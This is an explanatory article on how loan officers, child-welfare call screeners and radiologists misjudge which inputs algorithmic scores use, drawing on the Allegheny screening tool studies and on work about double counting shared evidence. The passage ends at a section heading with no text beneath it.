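# Operators' false beliefs about the inputs AI systems use

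## What it means for a system to use an input

Banks, courts, hospitals and child welfare agencies run many of their cases through software that returns a score or recommendation, then leave the decision to a person. The *operator* is the person who uses, reviews or can overrule the output in a particular case, such as a loan officer, judge, doctor, recruiter or call screener. Some operators' beliefs about which data went into the output are false, and a false belief can lead an operator to get a decision wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

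Suppose an applicant tells a loan officer that he lost his job three weeks ago. The bank's software still gives him a good score, and the officer approves the loan because she assumes the score accounts for the job loss. She is mistaken, because the bank's model takes no employment data. The job loss is what researchers call private information, meaning information with predictive value that the operator has and the system does not use. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* treats such information as a reason why people can sometimes improve on an algorithm that predicts better than they do on average.

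### Four meanings of "the system uses it"

If a bank employee asks a colleague whether the scoring system uses employment data, "yes" could mean that the bank collects the data, that it supplies the data to the model, that the data can change the score, or that the data made much difference to a particular applicant's score.

An *input*, or feature, is a piece of data that a system receives when it makes a decision. Much of what an organisation knows never becomes an input. Screeners at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. It computes a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report of suspected neglect or abuse that they assess. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes how screeners can consult hundreds of administrative data elements, including records of criminal history and earlier child welfare involvement,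 and also hear what the caller says. The model does not receive the caller's account, and its only information about the allegation is a broad category, such as "Neglect" or "Caregiver Substance Abuse", according to *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022).

An input can also differ from the fact it is meant to record. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) formally distinguishes a person's true features from the inputs an algorithm receives. The two normally match, but this isn't guaranteed. If the bank's model did take an employment field, and the field still read "employed" three weeks after the dismissal, the officer would be right that the model received employment status but wrong about which value it received.

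Receiving a piece of data is not yet using it. A *used input* is one whose change, while everything else stays fixed, can change the output. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, state the condition formally. Write the system as a function f(x, y), where x is the input in question and y stands for all the others. Then x is influential if and only if there are values x₁, x₂ and y such that

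f(x₁, y) ≠ f(x₂, y).

A system uses an input if changing that input alone can change the output. An input that a model multiplies by zero fails this condition, but the condition is otherwise easy to meet. The output only has to differ between two values of the input under one combination of the other inputs, however improbable that combination is. Suppose a lending model uses employment only for loans above $20,000. The model uses employment, but a change of job can't alter the score on a $5,000 loan. A separate measure is therefore needed for how much an input matters in a given case. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) describes one that replaces the input with values drawn at random from the population, keeps the other inputs fixed, and averages the change in the output. For employment on the $5,000 loan, that average is zero.

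People often mistake training data and outcomes for inputs too. Training data are the past cases from which developers derive a model, and the outcome is whatever the model predicts. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that its tool was developed from nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with 800 administrative data features available for the analysis, and that it estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. When a screener runs the tool on a new referral, the inputs are the records of the people named in that referral. Developers used the old cases to set the model's weights, and the tool does not use them again. The first version also predicted whether a family would be referred again, until the county dropped this outcome because high scores could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Earlier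 referrals are an input, so a screener who remembers only that the tool has something to do with re-referrals could be thinking of either the input or the former outcome.

### Proxies

A *proxy* is an input that carries information about something else. Removing a trait from the inputs does not remove the information that proxies carry about it. A lender can delete the race column, but where neighbourhoods are segregated, a model can still use postcodes to sort applicants partly by race. Adding inputs makes a removed trait easier to predict, and Datta and colleagues expect that, with enough inputs, almost any protected trait will be predictable from the whole set.

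A model does not necessarily use every trait it could predict. Datta and colleagues use the example of a retailer and pregnancy, prompted by the criticism Target drew in 2012 for predicting customers' pregnancies from their shopping. A retailer that takes pregnancy status from its pharmacy's prescription data uses it explicitly. A retailer that advertises baby products to people who buy prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion gets much the same result without a pregnancy field among its inputs. But if the retailer chooses advertisements based on a combination of purchases unrelated to pregnancy, its output does not depend on who is pregnant, even though its data would still reveal it. They therefore define proxy use as requiring both that an intermediate step in the computation be strongly associated with the trait and that this step affect the output.

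Their notion of a proxy is stricter than the everyday one, because the association has to hold in both directions. They measure its strength as

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z),

where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X for someone who knows Z, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The result is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each determines the other. A full postcode might predict race very well and still fall short of 1, since race does not tell anyone the postcode.

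"The score uses race" can mean that race is an input or that the score uses other inputs that correlate with race, and readers need to know which is meant before they can call the sentence true or false. Some Allegheny workers told Kawakami and colleagues that scores seemed to run higher for families from disadvantaged racial and economic backgrounds, but that they could not tell whether the cause was race and income themselves or other inputs that correlate with them. Their uncertainty was reasonable. An operator who saw no race on a list of inputs and concluded that the scores carried no information about race would hold a belief that the list does not support and that may well be false.

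### The ways of being wrong

A *mental model* is the set of beliefs an operator uses to explain and predict what the system does. Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, and compared parts of their mental models with the tool's published specification. Most of the workers' intuitions correctly identified inputs that the tool uses. The exceptions are examples of several kinds of error.

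Workers believed that a family's contact with public services, including welfare benefits, raised the score, and one supervisor named public assistance as one of the factors behind it. The tool had stopped using public welfare records in November 2018, when the developers changed the model. The workers' belief that the tool used these records had been correct until that change.

One call screener wrongly told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score. The screener then reran an existing case to which new allegations of neglect and caregiver substance abuse had been added, and saw the score rise.

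Mistakes about whether an input raises or lowers the score are harder to spot, because the operator has the right input in mind. Workers thought that a report with more people in it got a higher score. The weights for the numbers of alleged perpetrators, parents and victims are positive, but the weight for the number of children is negative. Beliefs can also be less detailed than the model's inputs. Workers thought that mental health treatment, along with other services, raised the score, but the model gives a small positive weight to a record of substance abuse and a small negative one to a record of neurotic disorders. A belief could also be too detailed, if an operator thought that the model used the caller's full account when it used only a category.

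In the Allegheny interviews, workers were uncertain how much weight the tool gave its inputs and where those inputs came from, but the interviews don't establish that workers were wrong about either. One screener conceded that staff keep assuming that some particular factor must be driving the score, but the researchers say it remains unclear how accurate workers' beliefs about weight are. Several workers wanted to know whether the tool drew on county databases that they could not open themselves. Hypothetical examples can illustrate both kinds of error. A loan officer would be wrong about weight if she blamed a low score on one missed payment that lowered it by only three points out of a hundred. She would be wrong about source if she took an income figure for verified tax data when the applicant had typed it into a web form.

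Not knowing which inputs a system uses is different from having a false belief about them. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, summarising the same interviews, writes that screeners did not know which data points the tool used or how it weighted them, and that they drew conclusions that were "not always accurate". Only the second finding describes false belief. A screener who says she has no idea what goes into the score may decide badly, but she has not said anything untrue about it.

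### Showing that a belief is false

To count a belief as false, a researcher needs a statement definite enough to be wrong and something to check it against. Getting such a statement can be hard. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) lists the usual question types: fact questions, which test whether people remember specific terms; simulation questions, which ask them to predict what the system will do; and articulation questions, which ask for an explanation in their own words. Its authors know of no shared guidelines for building such questionnaires, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

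Asking people to predict a system's output and asking them to describe how it works can also give different pictures of what they understand. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 Americans a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then asked them to predict which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher. The participants also described how they thought the ranking worked. Those whose description matched the algorithm completely predicted correctly 97.5% of the time, but 8% of all participants reached 80% accuracy or better with a description that matched weakly or not at all. When the algorithm ranked by likes alone, many people thought it used retweets, replies and views, and they still predicted correctly because those numbers rise and fall with likes. The participants were ordinary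 social media users, not operators, but an operator who learns from a stream of routine cases could make the same mistake, so her accurate predictions of the score are poor evidence that she knows the inputs.

Models that use different inputs can make almost the same predictions, as a credit example in *Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) shows. In the example, young applicants nearly always have low incomes and older ones high incomes. One model uses only income, another only age, and another a mixture, but their predictions for ordinary applicants are so similar that nobody could tell the models apart by watching them. A *counterfactual test* can distinguish them by changing one input and rerunning the system to see whether the output changes. If age is held at 25 while income is raised, the income model's prediction changes at some point, while the age model's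 never does. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a similar task for people, called counterfactual simulation, in which participants edit an attribute to get a different prediction. Someone who wrongly believes that a model uses age rather than income will tend to edit the wrong attribute.

The obvious way to check an operator's belief is to compare it with the developer's documentation, where the developer discloses it. Documentation takes little effort to consult and covers every input, and it showed that the belief about welfare records was false. But it goes out of date, and it may list what was available to the developers, like Allegheny's 800 features, without showing which items can change a score. A belief also has to be checked against the version in use on the day the operator expressed it.

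Model weights show more exactly whether and how a system uses an input. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, a weight of zero means that the input is not used, and the sign of any other weight shows whether increasing the input raises or lowers the score. But a weight describes the effect of changing one input alone, which operators rarely see. In Allegheny, adding a child who is also an alleged victim raises two counts whose weights have opposite signs, and adding an adult also adds that adult's history. The workers' rule that more people means a higher score could therefore be wrong about the weight on children and still predict most of the scores they saw. Whether the rule is a false belief depends on whether they meant the weight or the usual result. Models that do not simply add up their inputs may have no single weight for an input.

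A counterfactual test works on any system that someone can rerun, including one whose internal workings nobody can read. A change in the output shows that the system uses the input, provided that nothing else changed and the system gives the same answer to the same data. If the output stays the same, the system may still use the input, since the input might matter at other values or for other applicants, and a score in whole numbers can hide a small shift. The test also has to create unusual cases, such as a 25-year-old with a senior executive's income. Sen and colleagues prove that when such combinations are rare enough in the data, accuracy on ordinary cases does little to limit how a model treats them. The test may therefore reveal a dependence that seldom affects a real applicant.

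Allegheny's workers ran rough versions of this test. Some ran the tool with and without a family member and compared the scores, which shows the combined effect of that person's whole record but can't isolate any one input in it. One supervisor saw a score go from 14 to 7 on repeated runs with no apparent change in the data. Unless someone can explain a change like that, comparing two runs can't establish the effect of the input the worker meant to vary.

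### Why oversight depends on knowing some inputs

Operators' beliefs about a system's inputs matter because operators are there to oversee the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. In the paper's account, overseers monitor the system and intervene when something is wrong, and monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseers both notice it and interpret it correctly. Prior beliefs shape that interpretation. The paper's template for documenting an oversight arrangement covers the system's inputs, outputs and known limitations.

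Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw a similar conclusion from the theory of moral responsibility in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an effective overseer must have the power to change the result, self-control, fitting intentions, and "epistemic access", meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation. Participants in a study of oversight expressed a related need. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had psychologists and computer scientists check an AI system's grading of student tests. They identified four needs, one of which was insight into how the system reached its decisions.

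Sterz and colleagues require only that the overseer know enough to achieve her objectives, and how much is enough varies with the decision. The loan officer needed to know that the model took no input on employment, but she didn't need to know its weights, training data or formula. A call screener who suspects that a high score comes from two parents repeatedly reporting each other in a custody dispute needs to know not only that earlier referrals are an input, but also that they raise the score and roughly by how much.

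## How a wrong belief about inputs leads to a wrong decision

The loan officer who thought the bank's score reflected a job loss accepted a score she should have lowered. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong model such decisions in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. In their model, an outcome depends partly on public data, which both the algorithm and the person have, and partly on the person's private information. The algorithm makes a prediction from the public data, and the person has to combine it with what she knows.

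Suppose, for example, that the expected outcome is

Y = 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B,

where A is public and B is private. Think of Y as the number of units of a product that a shop will sell. Suppose also that B is zero on average and unrelated to A, so that an algorithm without B does best to predict 131 + 1.6A. For a product with A = 50 and B = 100, it predicts 211. The expected outcome is 286, and a forecaster who knows that the algorithm lacks B gets there by adding 75.

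A forecaster who thinks the algorithm already uses B has no reason to add anything, so she accepts 211, which is 75 too low. If the shop then switches to an algorithm that does use B and predicts 286, a forecaster who thinks B is still missing adds 75 and forecasts 361, which is 75 too high.

| Algorithm uses | Its prediction | Forecaster thinks it uses | Her forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
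| A | 211 | A | 286 | 0 |
| A | 211 | A and B | 211 | −75 |
| A and B | 286 | A and B | 286 | 0 |
| A and B | 286 | A | 361 | +75 |

Every forecaster in the table understands exactly how B affects sales. Those who forecast wrongly are mistaken only about the algorithm, but that mistake throws their forecasts off by the whole effect of B.

### Averaging instead of adjusting

People can also know the inputs and still combine the numbers badly. Balakrishnan and colleagues hypothesise that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and that they use the same weight in every case, whether or not they have valuable private information. They call this *naïve advice weighting*. If H is the person's own prediction, P is the algorithm's and w is the weight she puts on her own, her final forecast is

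F = wH + (1 − w)P.

Suppose a forecaster always gives equal weight to her own prediction and the algorithm's, and the algorithm doesn't use B. For the product with A = 50 and B = 100, she correctly predicts 286, averages it with the algorithm's 211 and gets 248.5. She has trusted the algorithm too much, because she knew B, an important input that it left out.

For another product, A is again 50 but B is zero, so the algorithm's 211 is exactly right. Suppose she overestimates the effect of A and predicts 241 herself. Her average is 226, which is 15 units away from the algorithm's prediction, with no private information to justify the difference. She has trusted the algorithm too little. Putting less weight on her own prediction would help with this product but hurt with the earlier one. No constant weight suits both, because she should depart from 211 by 75 units for the earlier product and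 not at all for this one. In an online demand-forecasting experiment that the three researchers ran, this bias raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Naïve advice weighting is distinct from a false belief about inputs, and it makes such beliefs matter less because the forecaster does the same calculation whatever she thinks the algorithm uses. If the algorithm includes B, she averages 286 with 286 and gets the right answer, even if she is convinced B is missing.

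A better method is to start from the algorithm's prediction and change it only for private information, which the person has and the algorithm doesn't use. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people directly how much to adjust the algorithm's prediction for this information, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves, in simplified models, that when human judgment contains random error, asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a forecast. The example suggests why, since the forecaster's overestimate of the effect of A would not have entered the result.

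But she can answer the question correctly only if she knows which inputs the algorithm uses. If she is wrong about whether it uses B, she adjusts by 75 when the right adjustment is zero, or by zero when it is 75. Averaging would have produced errors of zero and 37.5 in those two cases. Adjusting makes better use of private information than averaging does, but false beliefs about inputs can cause larger errors with adjusting.

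### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding 75 to a forecast that already includes B is *double counting*, which means adjusting a score for a fact it already reflects. This is harder to notice in practice than in the example, because a doctor or screener rarely has a separate number for each thing she knows. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a physician who doesn't realise that an AI recommendation already incorporates key test results, and so counts them again. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which the recommendation omits important facts about the patient and the physician trusts it over her own assessment.

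Their model treats evidence as a pool of separate cues, some of which the person has and some of which the AI has. Suppose a doctor has two test results, X₁ and X₂, and the AI has X₂ and X₃. Each is a log-likelihood ratio, a number that is positive if the result favours the disease and negative if it counts against it. Such numbers can simply be added when the cues are independent of one another, given whether the patient has the disease. All the evidence together comes to X₁ + X₂ + X₃. If the AI reports only its total and the doctor adds that to her own, she gets

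X₁ + 2X₂ + X₃.

If X₂, the cue that both totals share, is misleading, its error now counts twice. The operator has treated the two totals as independent, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

The *overlap*, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, which in this example is one half. Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI assistance into the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge and a penalty for combining the two badly. Assistance does harm when the penalty exceeds that value. With no overlap, correlation neglect does no harm, because the evidence really is independent. At intermediate levels of overlap, a weak AI can make a person less accurate than she is alone, since it gives her little new information and much that she will count twice. When overlap is high, the best decisions come from the person alone or the AI alone, never from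 the person with the AI's help.

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) find that a more capable AI can make a worker less accurate if she trusts it fully, ignores the overlap, and λ exceeds one half. They separate her awareness of the overlap, which is a belief about the evidence, from her trust in the AI, which is the weight she gives its evidence after allowing for any overlap she perceives.

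### What radiologists did with a second reading of the same X-ray

Radiology allows a test of these ideas because the doctor and the AI can read the same image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess cases drawn from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray, but the researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probability for each condition, both or neither. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and its only input was the X-ray. The clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, was therefore private to the radiologists.

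The radiologists gave a probability for each condition and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the pooled assessments of five experienced chest specialists. In two of the three versions of the experiment, with 68 radiologists between them, the same person assessed the same case both with and without the AI. One of these versions left at least two weeks between the two readings so that memory of the first would not affect the second.

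The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their predictions and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but they became no more accurate on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average deviation from the specialists' verdict by 4.0%. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range, and these gains and losses offset each other. Someone with correct beliefs who combined the evidence properly would not become less accurate by receiving more of it, so the radiologists were making some kind of mistake.

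To identify the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the 11,420 assessments for which they had readings with and without the AI:

log-odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without it).

A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count the AI's prediction only for what it added to her own reading. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and treated the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's reading. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight, and did not account for the fact that it came from an image they had also read.

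Ignoring the overlap can push a probability in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and is fairly sure that it indicates disease, but the AI gives a middling probability. Taken alone, that probability may count as evidence of disease because it is well above the disease's usual rate. But if the disease were present, an AI looking at the same shadow should have given a higher probability, so its prediction should make her less sure. In 22.5% of assessments, the AI's evidence pointed one way if treated as independent and the other way once the researchers took the radiologist's own reading into account. In these cases, AI assistance increased the average deviation from the specialists' verdict by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas correct updating would have reduced it by 0.085.

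The experiment is therefore good evidence that experts fail to discount evidence they share with an AI, but it doesn't show that they rely too heavily on the AI overall. If the estimated weights applied to each cue separately, a cue that both had would count 0.88 + 0.26 = 1.14 times, much closer to once than twice, and a cue that only the AI had would count 0.26 times. The exact weights are less certain than the finding about overlap. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' probabilities for miscalibration, b and d were 0.60 and 0.64, but the model that ignores overlap still fitted best. They had not preregistered this comparison of models.

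None of this shows that the radiologists had false beliefs about the inputs. Their instructions stated that the AI used only the X-ray, and they couldn't start until they had correctly answered a true-or-false question on whether it also used the clinical history. A participant could have guessed the answer, but of the 104 who commented on the tool at the end, only two seemed confused about it. Most of the radiologists probably knew the inputs and neglected the overlap anyway.

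The radiologists may have known that the AI uses the X-ray but thought that it responds to different features of the image than they do. If so, it would make sense for them to treat its prediction as an independent opinion. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists had a wrong mental model of the AI or failed to apply a correct one. The radiologists may also have given the AI little weight for reasons unrelated to its inputs. In work on fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) attribute people's weak response to AI more to overconfidence in their own judgment than to doubts about the AI.

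Shared data did no such damage in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial of 4,681 cases at a child protection agency. For randomly chosen reported families, the teams deciding whom to investigate could consult a risk score based on past child welfare records. The workers could already open those records, so in principle the score gave them no new information. Yet hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children in the group with the score, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

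Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on the present allegation and on what had changed in the family, which the score did not cover. Grimon and Mills think it helped that workers understood the algorithm's inputs. That is plausible, but the trial did not compare them with workers who misunderstood the inputs or were unsure of them, and the teams' habit of discussing each case may also have helped.

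### Records left unchecked and corrections nobody needed

A false belief about inputs can also affect what an operator checks. Suppose a lender's model uses missed payments, and those of someone with the same name have ended up in an applicant's file. The applicant scores 60 instead of 80, which puts him below the cut-off of 70. The loan officer believes that the model uses only income, debts and the size of the loan. She checks all three, finds them correct and turns him down, because she thinks she has checked everything that matters. An officer who had no idea what the model used might have asked someone or gone through the whole file.

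She could make a worse decision if she came across the missed payments by chance. Since she thinks the model doesn't use them, she would treat the payments and the low score as two separate warnings, although both came from the same wrong record. If the applicant then proved that the payments weren't his, she would think better of him but still trust the score of 60, because she would think the mistake could not have affected it.

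Operators can also correct for a trait that they wrongly think is an input. For example, a recruiter might believe that a hiring model deducts ten points for being a woman, and add ten points to every woman's score to compensate. If gender is not an input and no other input acts as a proxy for it, she has given women a ten-point advantage over equally qualified men. But if the model penalises career breaks, and this lowers women's scores by four points more than their later performance justifies, she is right to add points even though her belief about the input is false. She should have added four points, so her correction is six points too large.

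Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, study a related problem, in which people add their own beliefs about a group to a prediction that does not use group membership. In the simplest version of their model, a decision-maker starts by overestimating the difference between two groups. A prediction that ignores group membership shifts her estimates for both groups by the same amount, so the gap between her estimates does not change. A separate prediction for each group can narrow that gap.

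In a laboratory experiment by Gillis and colleagues, participants estimated people's scores on a maths test from their age, gender and education, with the average score of similar test-takers to help them. When that average combined men and women, participants gave women lower estimates than men on average, although the women had scored higher. When the average was specific to each gender, the difference in estimates was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers call these results preliminary. They attribute the gap mainly to participants misjudging how age and education relate to maths scores for each gender, rather than to marking women below men with similar profiles.

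The experiment suggests a case in which a false belief about the inputs would help, although it did not vary what participants believed about them. A participant who wrongly thought the combined average already allowed for gender would have had less reason to make the mistake of adding a gap of her own.

### When a false belief does no harm

Kong and colleagues show that trusting an AI too little can similarly compensate for double counting the evidence it shares with the operator. Suppose an operator has four equally informative cues and the AI has two, one of which she already has. Under the paper's formula, if she ignores the overlap but gives the AI's evidence two-thirds of full weight, she makes the same yes-or-no decisions as someone who fully trusts the AI and correctly accounts for the overlap. Persuading her to trust the AI more, without telling her about the overlap, would make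 her decisions slightly worse.

Distrust can easily go too far. Kong and colleagues analysed ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. People gave the AI's information a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. The researchers calculate that correcting this would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o and hardly at all with Llama. The data contained too little overlap to estimate reliably how well people allowed for it.

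Double counting can also leave a decision unchanged without a second error. In the same model, when the person and the AI have equally strong evidence, each total should get a weight of 1/(1 + λ). Someone who ignores the overlap gives each a weight of 1. This makes her too sure of her conclusion, but the sum has the same sign, so she still says yes to the same cases. The error matters when the decision depends on how sure she is, as when a surgeon operates only if the probability of disease is above 90%.

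Whether a wrong forecast changes the decision also depends on how finely the decision responds to the forecast. If the shop can order its product only in crates of 500, then forecasts of 211, 286 and 361 all lead it to order one crate. If it orders by the unit, every error leaves it with too much stock or too little. For a product whose B is zero, a false belief about B does not affect the forecast. A forecaster who wrongly thinks that the algorithm includes B is 75 too low when B is 100 and 75 too high when B is −100. Over many products her errors average out to zero, so a manager who checked only whether her forecasts were right on average would not notice them.

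A harmless belief can become harmful when the system changes. Until November 2018, the Allegheny tool took account of a family's welfare history, so a screener who did not separately consider that history would have avoided counting it twice. After the developers removed those records from the tool, the same habit would have left welfare history out of the decision altogether. This would have mattered only if the history still provided information about the child's risk that the remaining inputs did not.

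## Interviews, observation and surveys of people who work with scores

The hypothetical screener leaves welfare history out of her decision because she thinks the score covers it. Kawakami and colleagues heard the same belief from people who used the Allegheny tool at work. The researchers spent about 37.5 hours at the county's child welfare office, on two visits within two weeks. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which ended with the screener running the tool and making a recommendation, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. They asked the workers to think aloud as they decided, and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors for about 47 minutes each. The caseworkers who later investigate a family never see its score, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, so the tool's operators are the screeners and their supervisors.

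The tool had been in use for about five years, yet most of these workers knew very little about what data it used. One screener asked the interviewer which features it used, hoping to settle a long-standing question. Several remembered being trained some years earlier to run the tool and view the score, but few recalled anyone telling them what went into it. The screen showed only a number or a message about whether the case had to be investigated. The county published the model's documentation online but told its workers little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs.

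The workers developed their own theories. Screeners would look up a family's history and then bet with one another on what the score would be. They sat close together and talked it over when a score looked wrong, although the formal procedure assigns each case to one screener and one supervisor. Their guesses were often good. They talked mostly about how often people had reported the family before, how much contact it had had with public services, how many people were on the report, and how old the child was. They were right that earlier reports raise the score, and largely right that younger children get higher scores than teenagers. Some also knew how far to trust their own rules. One screener expected long histories to bring high scores, but said that this did not always happen and that there must be other factors.

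### Beliefs that were once true

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) makes two of the workers' errors easier to understand. It collects documents about how the developers built and changed the tool. The first version, which ran from August 2016 to November 2018, used records of public benefits, such as cash assistance and food stamps, but not the allegations in the current call. In version 2, introduced in December 2018, the developers removed the benefit records because the county's data had changed and no longer matched the data used to build the model. They also added birth records and broad categories of allegation.

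| What workers thought | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Records of welfare benefits count | True | False |
| Allegations have no effect | True | False |
| Earlier referrals count | True | True |
| Time in the county jail counts | True | True |

A screener who said in 2018 that the tool counted welfare records and ignored allegations would have been right about both. At least three of the screeners and three of the supervisors had used the tool since its introduction, so the most likely explanation is that people learned the first version and never properly learned the second. This is an inference, because Kawakami and colleagues do not link each belief to how long the person holding it had used the tool. A newer worker could have picked up the belief about welfare from a colleague, or from seeing families on benefits get high scores for other reasons.

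Screeners had traditionally relied on the allegation more than on anything else, and the county thought that leaving it out of version 1 might have made the score less convincing to them. The developers added it to version 2 because the workers wanted it. More than two years later, one screener and one supervisor knew that the type of allegation counted. Another screener and two more supervisors were unsure or thought that it made little difference, and one screener said that it made none. Only this last belief is plainly false, since an input can count and still have a small effect. Version 2 also had a new screen design, meant to signal to staff that the model was new, but the design could not show them which inputs had been removed.

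The belief about welfare is only partly false. Version 2 has no records of cash assistance or food stamps, but its inputs include a poverty rate and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth. One supervisor speculated that without public assistance "the computer can't judge me", which wrongly assumed that the tool used those benefit records and overlooked its other inputs. A poor family that has never claimed cash assistance may still have a birth that Medicaid paid for and an address in a poor area.

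A third apparent error, about mental health treatment, may not be an error. Kawakami and colleagues correct the workers by citing separate weights for substance abuse and neurotic disorders. But the developers removed most of the detailed behavioural health inputs from version 2, because the county had changed how it classified diagnoses. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists only whether the child, parent or alleged perpetrator has any behavioural health history. The developers planned to restore the diagnoses. If they had not done so by the time of the interviews, the separate weights belong to the older version, and the workers' rough idea that "treatment" counts would describe the inputs better than the correction does.

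### Family size and the highest-scoring child

The negative weight that Kawakami and colleagues report for the number of children poses the same problem. The list of weighted inputs for version 2 has no general count of children aged 3 to 18, but it has narrower items, such as whether the report names exactly three children who are not alleged victims. The negative weight may therefore also come from version 1, although the county could have changed the model again after it published the list in 2019.

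Another reason the workers may not be wrong to think that more people means a higher score is that the tool calculates a score for each child and shows the screener only the highest. Adding a child can therefore raise the displayed score, even though the weight on the number of children is negative. Suppose a report names one girl, who scores 12, and the screener adds her brother. The larger number of children lowers her score to 11. If her brother scores 15 because of his own history, the displayed score rises to 15, but if he scores 9, it falls to 11.

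One screener described a mother with no history of her own whose report became an automatic referral for investigation once the father was added. The screener blamed the long records of the families he had with other women, which is a better explanation than the number of people in the report.

The display also hid the effects of some inputs. When first introduced, version 2 showed a message instead of the score if the score was above 17 and the report named a child aged 16 or under. The developers expected this in about 24% of referrals. A worker who reran such a case with one detail changed would see the same message whether the score stayed at 18 or rose to 20, and might conclude that the detail did not affect the score.

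### From a belief to an override

A supervisor who wants to screen out a case with a score of 18 or more has to override the tool and write down why. Supervisors and screeners told Kawakami and colleagues they based their decisions mainly on the details of the allegation and the family's circumstances. But they also used their theories about the inputs to judge whether a score was too high or too low, and those judgements affected how much they relied on the score.

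Some of this was good oversight. Several workers had seen separated parents repeatedly report each other during a custody dispute. The workers correctly believed that every report raised the score, but they knew from the calls that the reports came from the dispute, so they gave the score less weight. In another case, the score seemed high mainly because the report included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the workers overrode it. They also investigated a family with a low score because a relative who worried them was visiting, which the tool could not take into account.

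This reasoning could also rest on false beliefs. One supervisor complained that public assistance and crimes "stay in the system" and drive the score without showing that a child is in danger. Workers often cited a family's contact with public services as their reason for disagreeing with a score. To the extent that they were discounting scores because of benefit records, they were correcting for an input that the developers had removed in 2018.

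The same supervisor thought teenagers reported for truancy got high scores because the tool drew on their records with various programmes, which had nothing to do with school attendance. This supervisor was also among those who were unsure about allegations or thought they mattered little. But truancy is one of version 2's allegation categories. If the model already scored truancy reports lower than neglect reports, then marking the score down because "it's only truancy" would count the same fact twice. The published list leaves out the weights, which the county gives out only on request, so it can't be used to tell whether the model did this.

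Correct beliefs could also cause problems. One screener knew that the type of allegation affected the score and was reluctant to "go super crazy on allegations" when filling in the form, in case this raised the score unfairly. This belief changed the input, so the supervisor who received the case would see a score that reflected the screener's caution, with nothing to indicate that it did.

Researchers also cannot infer a worker's beliefs from her decisions. The county's analysts held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the tool. Some workers said they sometimes went along with scores they thought were wrong, and others wanted to avoid the paperwork of overriding. A supervisor who accepts a score of 19 may believe that it takes account of the allegation, or may believe that it doesn't but not want to be seen overriding the tool again. The researchers did not follow the families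 afterwards, so the study does not establish that a false belief led to a wrong decision in any particular case.

### Opposite facts in another county

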